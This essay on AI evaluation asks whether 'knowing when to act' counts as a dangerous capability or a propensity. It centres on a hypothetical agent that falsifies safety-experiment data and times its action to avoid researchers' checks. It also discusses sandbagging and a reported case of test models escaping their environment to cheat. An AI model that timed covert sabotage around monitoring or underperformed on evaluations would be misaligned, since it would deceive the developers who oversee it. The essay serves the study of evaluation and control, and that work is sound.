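# Whether knowing when to act is part of a dangerous capability

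## Capability, propensity and the question about timing

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would make serious harm, such as a large cyberattack or the sabotage of safety research, materially easier to cause. These tests depend on distinguishing what a model can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). For most skills the distinction is easy to draw. For example, whether a model can write working code is a separate question from whether it will write malicious code. Knowing when to act is harder to classify. A model might carry out every step of a harmful plan but choose a time or target that makes the plan fail. It is unclear whether such a model lacks the dangerous capability or has it and uses it badly.

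Suppose an AI agent (a model that works through long tasks on its own, with access to files and tools) runs safety experiments at a company that develops AI. Testers put a copy of it in a closed replica of the company's systems and tell it to falsify a particular experiment at a particular time, so that an unsafe model looks safe. The agent finds the data, alters the figures and writes a believable summary, and it succeeds every time. Next the testers give it the same goal but let it choose which experiment to falsify and when, including waiting for a good opportunity. It acts on an afternoon when two researchers are repeating the same experiment by hand. The researchers compare figures, notice the mismatch and shut off its access. In the next run the agent again chooses a bad time.

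One developer has had to judge a case close to this invented one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was already using heavily for its own work. Anthropic thought the model might be able to perform every task in its sabotage scenarios, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and the freedom to fail and try again. A real saboteur can't count on the last two. The company therefore put little weight on ordinary limits to the model's skill and asked whether it could act covertly and succeed on the first try. Anthropic listed acting only at the right moment among the abilities this would take. The model did not do this reliably in tests, which were not designed to measure that ability.

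### Can and would

A *capability* is something a model can do when someone sets it to the task under suitable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats a definition from philosophy on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". The word is in quotation marks because an instruction is enough to make a model try, whether or not it has wishes. One poor performance does not prove that the capability is missing, because a model can have a competence and fail to show it on a given occasion.

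Testers therefore try to remove every cause of failure except inability. This is called *elicitation*, which means drawing out what a model can already do through prompting, tools or light further training. It can make a very large difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the gap between the last two figures matters here because it shows that capability tests find some abilities only by letting the model fail first.

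Sources disagree about what it shows if the model still fails after all this help. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, part of a textbook on AI safety, presents tests for dangerous capabilities as a way to put an upper bound on risk. Barnett and Thiergart deny that such tests can do this, because testers have no way to know when they have elicited everything a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the more cautious reading. The company treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound, and it has sometimes counted a model as over a threshold merely because it could not rule the possibility out. Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger logic, since success proves that a model can do something, while failure proves only that these testers, with these tools, did not get it to. Testers aim for an upper bound, and how close they come depends on how hard they tried to elicit the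 capability. The agent's failures are therefore weak evidence of inability until someone has made a serious attempt to improve its timing.

*Propensity* means what a model tends to do when nothing forces the choice. To test it, evaluators stop helping the model and observe what it chooses. For example, *PropensityBench* (2025) uses 5,874 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model spreading beyond its own environment). It gives models simulated versions of dangerous tools and records what they choose under pressures such as scarce resources. Because the tools are simulated, it doesn't matter whether a model could have done the dangerous thing unaided. Many of the models could not, but they still frequently chose the high-risk tools. They had the inclination without the skill, which is the reverse of the opening case.

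Developers and regulators distinguish capability from propensity mainly because they need each to assess a different part of risk. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, evaluators need to know a system's dangerous capabilities to assess the hazard, and its propensities to assess how likely the hazard is to turn into harm. Anthropic estimates risk the same way. A model must attempt a harmful action and succeed at it to cause harm, so the company assesses the attempt and its success separately. Neither measurement can replace the other. Across the models in *PropensityBench*, the correlation between general quality and safe behaviour was only about 0.10, so an evaluator can infer almost nothing about what a model is inclined to do from how strong it is.

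When a criminal uses a model, the criminal supplies the intention, and the model's own propensities matter only insofar as they lead it to refuse. Propensities can also change with a new prompt or further training, which makes them an unreliable basis for a safety argument. Developers may have to rely on them anyway. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) concentrates on propensities because limits in capability are, on its account, ceasing to be what prevents dangerous behaviour. If that is right, developers are running out of safety arguments based on what a model can't do. For Mythos Preview, one of the few left concerned timing.

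Capability and propensity are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. CeSIA points out that truthfulness involves both, because a model has to know the truth and also be disposed to report it. A rise in truthful answers may mean only that the model knows more. Timing could also involve both.

### When a capability is dangerous

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno compares the harm to a gate at some height and the actor's resources to a ladder, to which the model adds rungs. A state or a criminal group already has much of the ladder, while a novice has very little, so the same model can be dangerous when one actor uses it but not when another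 does. In some cases the actor is the model itself. On this approach, a *dangerous capability* is one that makes a specified serious harm materially easier for someone, or for the model itself, to bring about, so an ability can be impressive and still be harmless.

In the opening case, it matters a good deal which harm is specified. If the harm is "someone alters the data of a safety experiment", the agent can do this alone. If it is "the company releases an unsafe model because it believes the altered data", the main constraint is that colleagues check one another's work, and the agent acting alone has hardly weakened that constraint. Musheno counts a capability as significantly dangerous when it lets more people do the harm or substantially increases the harm's speed, scale, reliability or concealment. Timing directly affects reliability and concealment.

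European rules leave open whether knowing when to act is part of a dangerous capability. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary tool that developers can use to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its *Safety & Security Chapter* concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's online text of the chapter defines elicitation broadly, covering propensities as well as capabilities, but has no entry for "capability". An appendix instead lists capabilities, including operating autonomously, long-horizon planning and strategising, and evading human oversight. It describes propensities as inclinations or tendencies and lists them separately, including the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways and a "lack of performance reliability".

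The agent fits both the Code's list of capabilities and its list of propensities. Picking a moment when nobody will check looks like both strategising and evading oversight, so an agent that picks badly falls short on two listed capabilities. But an agent that performs the sabotage perfectly in one test and botches it in the next also looks unreliable, and the Code lists unreliability as a propensity.

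Whether timing counts as a capability or a propensity matters to companies that sign the Code, because its chapter requires them to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and only permits them to add propensities. If a company's next tier is "can sabotage safety research", an agent with poor timing may fall below that tier when timing counts as a capability. If timing counts as a propensity, the agent has reached the tier, and the company must show that the remaining risk is acceptable on other grounds. OpenAI's framework illustrates the middle of its loss-of-control tiers with a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". That wording treats finding the gap as part of the capability, but not the motive for exploiting it. A gap in monitoring is often a place rather than a moment, so the example doesn't settle the question, but it gives some support to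 treating a sense of opportunity as part of what a model can do.

### Two verdicts

One view of the opening case is that the agent lacks the capability. The harm of concern is a false safety result that the company believes, and the agent can't produce one on its own. It can alter figures, but that is much less useful to a saboteur. It succeeded in the first test because the testers had done part of the job for it.

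The rival view is that the agent has the capability but uses it badly. Given a good moment, it did everything the sabotage required every time. A locksmith who breaks into a house while the owners are home eating dinner has made a foolish choice, but still knows how to open a lock. Evaluators already recognise failures of roughly this kind. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes tasks on which a system fails because its propensities distort its decisions, rather than because it lacks the capability.

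The choice between them determines what a developer may claim. If the agent lacks the capability, the developer can offer an *inability argument*, that the model could not cause this harm even if it tried. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes such a claim, about the model's "inability" to undermine the company's checks on its behaviour, and keeps it separate from the claim about what those checks found. An inability argument is attractive because it holds whatever the model's goals and whoever instructs it. If the agent has the capability but uses it badly, the developer can claim only that it probably would not cause the harm, since it would be likely to spoil its own attempt. That claim has some value, but it could stop being true if a user, a new prompt or a little extra training improves the agent's timing.

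The two claims also call for different precautions. CeSIA contrasts a model that can't yet carry out an attack with one that tries and fails, and suggests that the first might need less monitoring than a model whose attempts the monitors keep catching. This advice is hard to apply to the agent in the opening case, which tries but fails because of something it perhaps can't yet do, namely choose the right time to act. A company that reduced its monitoring because of that inability would be removing what made the agent's timing bad.

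The argument so far doesn't depend on whether the model has a harmful goal. In the opening case, the testers supplied the goal. Musheno notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, or misaligned without being dangerous, where "misaligned" means behaving in ways its developers and users didn't intend. A model can also cause harm while pursuing some other goal. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its security tests had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Anthropic's assessment covers harmful actions whether the model intends the added risk or creates it as a side effect, but it excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. For any of these goals, one can still ask whether the model would choose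 a moment when the action would succeed.

Capability and propensity are easier to separate as questions than in the evidence. Anthropic reasoned, roughly, that its earlier models probably had no bad aim, because they could not have reliably hidden one across a huge volume of use and nobody saw warning signs. This inference depends on the models being bad at covert action, which includes choosing when to act. A model with excellent timing might do nothing suspicious for months, and Anthropic allows that a misaligned model could in principle decide never to act because it can't risk getting caught. A model might also time its actions badly in a test on purpose, which would be a form of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic thought this unlikely for Mythos Preview but could not rule it out.

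More testing of the usual kind won't by itself decide between the verdicts, because the tester has to choose one before starting. A capability test gives the agent as much help as possible. If that help includes telling the agent when to act, the agent passes without having its timing measured. If the tester leaves the timing open and watches what the agent does, the procedure closely resembles a propensity test, even though it may reveal an inability.

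## What knowing when to act consists of

The agent that falsified safety data failed only at choosing its moment. *Selection* means choosing the moment and target of an action, including choosing not to act, and *execution* means carrying out the action's steps once those are settled. People choose their moments badly for different reasons, some of which are not inabilities, so selection isn't simply a skill that a model either has or lacks.

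### The parts of selection

An agent first has to recognise that there is an occasion to act. A lifeguard may be skilled at rescues and still miss a swimmer who is drowning silently.

The agent also has to estimate its own chance of success. A driver waiting to pull out onto a busy road needs to know the vehicle as well as the traffic, because a gap long enough for a small car may be too short for a loaded van.

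Even a good chance can be worth refusing. Suppose a couple selling their house get a decent offer in the first week. They could judge that offer correctly and still sell too early, because whether they should take it depends on offers that nobody has made yet. They need some idea of how many more buyers will come, what those buyers might pay and what waiting will cost.

The best time to act can also depend on the target. An employee who wants a pay rise may be able to choose which manager to ask, and the week before the budget closes may be a good time to ask one but a terrible time to ask another.

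An agent that has worked all this out can still fail to behave accordingly. An angler who feels a nibble should wait until the fish has taken the hook, but beginners who know this pull anyway. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes laboratory tasks that come close to separating recognition from restraint. In one, images appear in a continuous stream, most of them for 800 milliseconds and about a tenth for 1,120, and people press a button only when an image has stayed longer. Pressing is easy but spotting the longer images is hard, and people get noticeably worse at it within three minutes. In another, numbers appear one at a time and people press for every number except 3. Anyone can recognise a 3, but they have to stop themselves pressing as they did for the other numbers, so some researchers have argued that this task measures restraint as well as attention.

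The opposite failure is to hold back when the right moment comes. A child beside a turning skipping rope may repeatedly see the right moment to jump in but not jump. An onlooker could easily conclude that the child can't tell when to jump.

### Knowing how without knowing when

Educational psychologists call much of this *conditional* knowledge, which is knowing when to use a strategy and why it is relevant. Schmitt (2021) distinguishes it from *declarative* knowledge, which is knowing that something is so, and *procedural* knowledge, which is knowing how to proceed. The same division appears in several earlier works, including a 1983 paper by Paris, Lipson and Wixson. A pupil who lacks conditional knowledge may know that rereading helps people understand a difficult passage, and be able to reread, yet carry on to the bottom of a page that made no sense.

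Calling a sense of timing "knowledge" suggests that it is part of what someone can do. But a pupil who doesn't reread something may still know that they should. Perhaps they would say "I should reread this" if a teacher asked, and just didn't think of it.

Developmental psychologists met this problem when they studied how children memorise things. Brown and Campione (1977), in *Memory Strategies in Learning*, explain John Flavell's distinction between two reasons a child might not benefit from a memory strategy. A child with a *mediation deficiency* uses the strategy but remembers no better. A child with a *production deficiency* can use the strategy when told to, and benefits from it, but doesn't use it unprompted. *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* describes production deficiency as a matter of timing, in that the child does not spontaneously produce the helpful words "at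 the appropriate time".

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Flavell, Beach and Chinsky published in 1966. They showed 60 children pictures of common objects and pointed to several in turn. The children then had to point to the same pictures in the same order, sometimes after waiting 15 seconds behind the lowered visor of a toy space helmet. Repeating the names helps with this task, but the experimenters never suggested it. One experimenter, who had practised lip-reading, watched for children who did it anyway. Of the five-year-olds, 90% never named a picture during the task, compared with 40% of the seven-year-olds and 15% of the ten-year-olds. All but two of the 20 five-year-olds could name the pictures adequately when asked, so not knowing the names doesn't explain why so few named them during the task.

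*Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (Elliott, Morey and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 977 children in 17 laboratories. Older children again named the pictures more often, but the contrast was much weaker. Only 53 of the 220 five-year-olds (24%) never named them. Some of the difference from the original may come from the procedure, because each child had 16 trials instead of six and so more chances to speak at least once. But that can't be the whole explanation, because about 40% of the five-year-olds spoke on at least half of their trials, compared with 5% in the original. Production deficiency therefore seems to be real but less common at that age than the first experiment suggested.

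The replication also found that children were less able to name the pictures than the original result implied. When told to name them aloud as they appeared, many struggled to keep up, and some stopped unless reminded. Naming one picture on request is easier than naming a series on time while trying to remember it, so someone who tests only the easier task may credit a child with an unused ability that the child only partly has. It is also unclear how much the silent children would have gained from naming the pictures. Five- and six-year-olds who named them remembered more, but they may have had better memories to begin with. *The development of memory maintenance strategies*, a training study of children aged five to nine, supports the view that children rehearse more as they get older because their memory capacity grows, which would make rehearsal partly a result of better memory.

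Whether an action is "unprompted" is also a matter of degree. *Production Deficiency of Nonverbal Mediators in Young Children* (1968) reports a similar experiment with 80 children, in which the experimenters varied how strongly they hinted that the children should use a nonverbal memory aid. Kindergartners needed a stronger hint than first graders.

According to Brown and Campione, young children who can rehearse don't do so because they don't realise they need to. In one study they describe, experimenters showed children up to ten pictures and asked whether they could remember them all. More than half of the nursery and kindergarten children said that they could remember ten, which would be unrealistic even for an adult. A child who expects to succeed without effort has no reason to rehearse, so failing to recognise when to rehearse would come from misjudging one's own chances of remembering.

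Experience improves such estimates, though some children need their results pointed out to them. Brown, Campione and a colleague gave children with learning difficulties two days of practice at predicting how many pictures they would remember. Among those with a mental age of about six whose predictions had been unrealistic, 62% became realistic if the experimenters told them how they had done after each attempt, compared with 9% if they predicted and recalled without being told. Brown and Campione still count the programme as a failure because the improvement didn't carry over to other tasks.

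Training in rehearsal had the same problem. In one of Brown and Campione's studies, eight of ten trained participants were still rehearsing six months later on the task they had trained on. On a different task that called for the same strategy, they showed no sign of rehearsing and did no better than untrained people. They had kept the procedure, but only one occasion for using it. Explaining the strategy to children doesn't reliably solve this. Kramer and Engle (1981), in *Teaching Awareness of Strategic Behavior in Combination with Strategy Training*, combined practice with lessons about why and when rehearsal helps, and recall improved on the trained task but not on new ones. Some children could describe the strategy but didn't use it consistently.

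Another of the training programmes suggests that timing also matters within a task. Adolescents with intellectual disabilities saw six items one after another and then had to say where one of them had appeared. Their teachers first taught them to rehearse the first three items and look quickly at the rest, and accuracy rose from 36% to 65%. The unrehearsed items fade within moments, so a student has to check those first when searching their memory. The teachers had assumed that students would work this out for themselves, but when they taught this order as well, accuracy passed 80%. Timing may also matter within a long plan, because even if someone else starts it at a good moment, the agent must still choose when to take some of the later steps.

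### Telling and willing

These experiments compare what people do with and without a prompt, but they don't measure how well someone distinguishes good occasions for acting from bad ones. *Signal detection theory* measures this separately from how eager the person is to act. It grew out of research on the senses, in which an observer repeatedly says whether a faint signal is present, but it applies to any repeated choice between acting and not acting.

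Suppose for simplicity that the employee who brings requests to a manager faces only good moments (the manager would agree) and bad ones (the manager would refuse). Asking at a good moment is a *hit*, and staying quiet at one is a *miss*. Asking at a bad moment is a *false alarm*, and staying quiet at one is a *correct rejection*. Two proportions describe all four outcomes. The hit rate, H, is the share of good moments at which the employee asks, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of bad moments at which the employee asks.

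The theory assumes that everything the employee notices about a moment adds up to a single impression of how promising it is. Good moments look more promising on average, but the impressions overlap, since a manager may smile on a bad day. In the standard version, the impressions from good and bad moments form two bell curves of equal width, and the employee asks whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It describes how well the employee tells good moments from bad ones, whatever the threshold. *Readiness to act* is how promising a moment must look before the employee asks, and the theory measures it by a *criterion*, c.

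Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and F are enough to recover both quantities. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an experiment on mental imagery, uses the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the area under the curve is to the left of its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. By symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

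The formulas follow from centring the curve for bad moments at 0 and the curve for good moments at d′, with the threshold at k. The share of bad moments above the threshold then depends only on k, and z(F) is −k. The good moments are centred d′ higher, so z(H) is d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d′. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives c as k − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two centres. A positive c therefore means that the employee is cautious, and a negative c means that the employee is quick to act.

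Now compare three employees.

| Employee | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Indiscriminate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quick employee and the cautious one are equally good at reading the manager. They differ only in how promising a moment must look before they ask, so if the quick one became as cautious as the other, their results would be the same. The indiscriminate employee does no better than chance, asking just as often at bad moments as at good ones. More caution wouldn't help, because it would reduce well-timed and badly timed requests in the same proportion.

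Someone who looked at only one of the two rates would misjudge these people. The cautious employee and the indiscriminate one both seize half of the good moments, so their hit rates are identical. The quick employee and the indiscriminate one both ask at half of the bad moments, so their false-alarm rates are identical. Skinner and Giesbrecht complain of this problem in decades of research on why people who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes. Psychologists usually attribute the decline to weaker discrimination, but observers who had only become more cautious would also detect fewer events. Researchers can tell which has happened from the false-alarm rate, which rises when discrimination weakens and falls when caution increases.

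That remedy can't distinguish the two explanations if observers make almost no false alarms at the start, because the rate can then barely fall. d′ also can't be calculated directly at extreme rates, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Mistaking imagination for reality* uses a common correction, adding half a count to the relevant total, but the estimate of d′ then depends partly on that correction. Evaluators would have the same shortage of data for an AI agent that hardly ever attempts sabotage.

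A person can tell good moments from bad fairly well and still fail most of the time if good moments are rare. Suppose only one moment in ten is good. The quick employee would then succeed with about 16% of requests, the cautious one with about 26% and the indiscriminate one with 10%. The cautious employee still tells good moments from bad as well as when half the moments were good, but a manager who refuses three-quarters of that employee's requests might reasonably say that the employee has no sense of timing.

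Readiness to act can change without the person perceiving any better. According to Skinner and Giesbrecht, experimenters have shifted it by changing the instructions, the rewards or how common the targets are. These shifts suggest that readiness is an inclination, and often it is, but c gives only the position of the threshold, not the reason for it. One couple may accept the first offer for their house because they hate waiting, and another because they wrongly believe that no one else will want it. Both are equally ready to sell, but the second couple are mistaken about later offers. The basic theory doesn't distinguish between them because it treats each occasion separately.

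The hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) can also miss unused abilities, because they describe what someone does, which may fall short of what that person could tell if asked. A child who never rehearses has an H and F of zero, which looks like extreme caution, but the child may never have considered rehearsing. Similarly, an employee who could say at once whether the manager was in a good mood, but who never thinks to look up before speaking, would have a d′ of 0, just like someone who can't read faces.

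"Selects poorly" can therefore mean that an agent can't discriminate, that it has an ability it doesn't use, or that it sets its threshold higher or lower than an observer thinks wise. The agent that altered the safety data acted while two researchers were repeating the experiment by hand. It may have been unable to work out that their figures would expose the change. It may have been able to work this out if asked, but never checked who was using the data. Or it may have seen the risk and accepted it. Its two failures are consistent with all three explanations, but only the first would support an inability argument.

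## Whether an ability includes choosing the occasion for it

Someone who can carry out a procedure but can't tell when to use it may seem to have only part of a skill. Plato makes this argument in the *Phaedrus* (fourth century BC, translated by Harold North Fowler in 1914). Socrates imagines a man telling two doctors that he can use drugs to warm people, cool them or make them vomit. The man thinks this makes him a physician, and that he can make anyone else one by teaching them the same things. Socrates' companion Phaedrus expects the doctors to ask whether the man also knows whom to treat in these ways, when, and how much. If he said no, but that his pupils would work that out themselves, the doctors would think he was mad. Socrates says the man knows "the preliminaries of medicine, not medicine itself".

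Socrates is criticising how public speaking was taught. Teachers of his time taught devices such as brevity and appeals to pity, but left pupils to work out how to use them in an actual speech. Socrates thinks this teaching is incomplete, because a speaker also has to know which kinds of people respond to which kinds of speech, recognise such people on meeting them, and know when to speak and when to keep silent.

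Plato's argument depends on medicine being meant to heal. A drug doesn't heal if the wrong patient takes it, so someone who can't tell who should take it can't do a doctor's job. But the man can still make people vomit, and nobody in the dialogue denies it. If he wanted to make a rival ill, he might need to learn very little more. Whether he lacks an ability therefore depends on whether the ability in question is producing an effect or restoring health.

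Aristotle similarly writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it is easy to know about honey, wine and surgery, but that knowing how, to whom and when to apply them to produce health is no less an achievement than being a doctor. He makes the same point about character, writing that anyone can get angry or give away money, but it is hard to do so at the right time and towards the right person.

Aristotle also distinguishes skill from practical wisdom, which is good judgement about how to act and live. One difference is that a deliberate mistake counts against a person's wisdom but not their skill. Stanley and Williamson's *Skill* (2017) illustrates this with games, in which only a very skilled player can lose deliberately without it looking deliberate.

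"Good timing" can therefore mean acting when the action would work or acting when one ought to. A surgeon who operates at the medically ideal moment on a patient who has refused the operation has skill but not wisdom, and a saboteur needs only the skill. So Aristotle's remark about doctors gives some reason to think that a dangerous capability includes knowing when the action would succeed, but his remarks on virtue give no reason to think that it includes good judgement about whether to act at all.

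### Knowing how and knowing when

Ryle (1946) argues in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that no stock of facts is enough to make someone act intelligently. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all from memory but still plays badly. He probably won't think of the right maxim when he needs it, and if he does, he may not see that it applies.

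Teaching the opponent another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he would also have to know when to use that one. Ryle thinks the same regress defeats any theory on which an act is intelligent only because the agent first thought intelligently about a rule. That thinking would itself be an act, so it would need earlier intelligent thinking, and nobody could begin.

Ryle concludes that acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, rather than thinking and then acting. Likewise, a room's tidiness isn't an extra piece of furniture. On this view, one couldn't remove a chess player's sense of timing and leave the ability to play intact.

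Ryle's argument is convincing for his own examples, such as playing chess, making jokes and conducting battles, because these activities require judgements of timing throughout. A single instruction about when to act could not fix the stupid player's chess. The argument is weaker where one instruction can replace the agent's judgement of timing, as it did in the sabotage test. The testers named an experiment and a time, and the agent did everything else correctly.

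His chess player example shows more clearly how to test timing. Testers have to watch the model choose when to act, because it might give excellent answers to written questions about when a saboteur should act and still act at the wrong time. Some children in the memory experiments similarly could describe a strategy that they didn't consistently use.

In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson replied to Ryle that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of acting, that it is a way to ride one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that one version of Ryle's regress needs the premise that people must contemplate a fact before they can use it. Carl Ginet had already described an ordinary case in which someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, using their knowledge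 that this opens the door, but doesn't put that knowledge into words, even silently.

That stops the regress, but it doesn't explain what the stupid chess player is missing. Stanley and Williamson answered that a person must know the relevant fact in a practical way, which memorising a sentence doesn't guarantee. Critics have suspected that this "practical way" is Ryle's knowing how under another name.

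On the 2001 account, "how" and "when" introduce different questions, and a person can know the answer to one without the other. The sabotage agent could know a way to alter the figures without knowing a good time to do it. But both are the same kind of knowledge. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Stanley's later book on the subject makes this point with tennis, where knowing when to go for a winning shot is as practical as knowing how to serve. If so, it would be odd to count a model's knowledge of how to do something as capability and its knowledge of when to do it as mere inclination, though the two could still be separate capabilities.

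Stanley and Williamson (2017) define skill at an activity as a disposition to form the knowledge that guides it as each situation arises. A skilled fencer tends to know whether and when to attack, and a skilled conversationalist tends to know when to speak and when to stop. No general formula could supply this knowledge in advance, because it concerns a particular opponent or conversation at a particular moment. In cricket, where a ball may travel at 160 kilometres an hour, good batsmen choose a shot partly by watching the bowler's arm before the ball leaves the hand.

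By this standard the sabotage agent has some skill at sabotage, but not much. Skill comes in degrees, and a person can improve by learning the relevant facts sooner, learning more of them or learning better ones. An agent that knew everything about the data but nothing about who was using it would be partly skilled.

For safety, however, a developer needs to measure whether an agent can bring about the harm, with or without much skill. Stanley and Williamson distinguish skill from strength, speed and stamina. Two people who lift weights with the same technique are equally skilled, even if one can lift 150 pounds and the other only 100. An unskilful boxer may win through strength alone, and a clumsy saboteur that works very fast might likewise do great harm.

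Defining skill as a disposition also raises a problem. Riley (2017), in *What skill is not*, points out that a skilled person may be disposed not to use the skill, and even not to form the knowledge that would guide it. A reformed pickpocket who has trained herself not to notice open handbags hasn't lost her skill by doing so. Similarly, a model that never looks for gaps in oversight might be good at finding them if it looked.

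### What it takes for a model to have a capability

Accounts of human skill rely on knowledge and will, which a model may not have. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to do without them. They propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried", and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* repeats this definition. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, finds the same basic idea in David Hume's work of 1748 and G. E. Moore's of 1912. Moore argued that people could have acted otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to.

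Under this analysis, testers must first say what they are testing. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. They treat its instructions, supporting software and any output filters as *background conditions*, like the lighting in a room where someone takes a test. If the supporting software becomes complex enough, they think it better to treat the whole system as a new model. Testers of an AI agent therefore need to decide whether, for example, a tool that tracks what colleagues are doing is part of the agent or its surroundings.

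Testers then have to specify what counts as doing X. Harding and Sharadin use the example of testing whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester could hand him vases and mark his answers against what experts already know. Each vase is a *query*, an occasion for showing the ability, and the *success condition* is that Kevin's verdict is correct. If all the vases came from another dynasty, his score would be weaker evidence of his ability to judge Ming vases.

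Kevin might do badly because the room is dark, but he has the ability if he would reliably succeed under some background conditions. Testers use elicitation to search for such conditions for a model.

Even reliable success can be misleading evidence of an ability. Kevin may be sorting the vases by how worn they are, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases by counting only outputs that are best explained as directed at X, and they mean nothing more than this by "trying".

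They propose a test for whether a model is trying to do X. If it is, its output should change when testers change something relevant to X, and stay the same when they change something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would fail the first check.

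Testers discard the outputs that weren't attempts and see how often the rest succeeded. The model has the capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, because there is little evidence either way.

### Two descriptions of the same agent

Let X be "perform these steps", meaning alter the data of a named experiment at a named time and write a believable summary. The sabotage agent can do X. It was presumably trying, and it succeeded every time. If the testers had named another experiment, it would have altered that one, and if they had only reworded the instruction, it would have done the same as before.

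Now let X be "deceive this organisation for a year without being found out". The agent has to find its own opportunities. Two failed runs wouldn't show that the agent can't do X, since Harding and Sharadin require a search for better conditions, so suppose it keeps failing however the testers prompt it.

The agent might succeed if the testers gave it a prompt listing exactly when to act throughout the year. Although the prompt is a background condition, this success wouldn't show that the agent had the capability. Harding and Sharadin consider a similar trick, in which the prompt contains the answer and the model only repeats it, and their test for trying would expose this one. If the testers changed the researchers' schedules but not the list, the agent would still act at the listed times, so it wouldn't be choosing times to avoid discovery. A general reminder to check who is using the data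 would be different, because the agent would still have to work out what to do with the information. If the reminder made it succeed, it had the capability all along.

The test for trying can also lead testers to find an inability in a perceptive agent before they find one in an oblivious agent. Suppose an agent ignores its colleagues and acts on the same afternoon whether or not they are repeating the experiment. Because it doesn't respond to a change that matters a great deal to avoiding discovery, a strict tester could conclude that it wasn't trying to avoid discovery and discard all its runs, leaving no evidence about whether it can. An agent that noticed its colleagues but misjudged them would count as trying and failing, so its runs would be kept as evidence of an inability.

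Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural test is only one way to detect trying, and suggest that researchers may sometimes have to examine the model's internal workings. A more lenient test seems better for timing. If the agent hides its changes and adapts its cover story to the organisation, that is good evidence that it is trying to deceive without being found out, even if it ignores one important fact.

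Defenders of the view that the agent has the capability could point instead to what Harding and Sharadin say about filters. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model can't do harm in that setting, but it keeps its general ability to do so, just as a person can still break vases when the only vase nearby is in thick bubble wrap. Perhaps the researchers who repeat experiments are like the filter, and only stop the agent from using an ability it has.

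The comparison fails if the organisation's checks have gaps. A perfect filter would stop any model, but colleagues who check only some experiments on some days would catch a saboteur with poor timing and miss one with good timing. One way to tell whether a failure is due to the agent or its surroundings is to ask whether a better agent would succeed in the same place. If it would, the original agent lacks something the better one has.

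### General abilities and particular occasions

Philosophers distinguish a *general* ability from a *specific* one, which is an ability to do something on a particular occasion. In *Agents' Abilities* (2003), Alfred Mele writes that he is able to play golf, but not at that moment, because he is in an office too small to hold a golf course. In Harding and Sharadin's example, "Jian can hit a home run" ascribes a general ability, and "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" ascribes a specific one. They analyse general abilities.

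A general ability might seem not to include timing, because failing on a bad occasion doesn't disprove the ability. Jian can still hit home runs even if the next pitch is too wide to reach, and a saboteur might be able to deceive an organisation even if it can't do so while two people are checking.

But batters also choose which pitches to swing at, and matches include bad pitches that a good batter lets go. Someone who hits home runs off perfect practice pitches but swings at everything in a match has the general ability to hit home runs in practice. It is much less clear that they have the equally general ability to hit home runs in matches.

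Choosing the occasion is therefore different from having a specific ability. On the bad afternoon, no saboteur could have altered that experiment undetected, but one with good timing would have recognised this and waited. To choose well, an agent must know at least roughly what it can do on each occasion, and that knowledge can be part of a general ability.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

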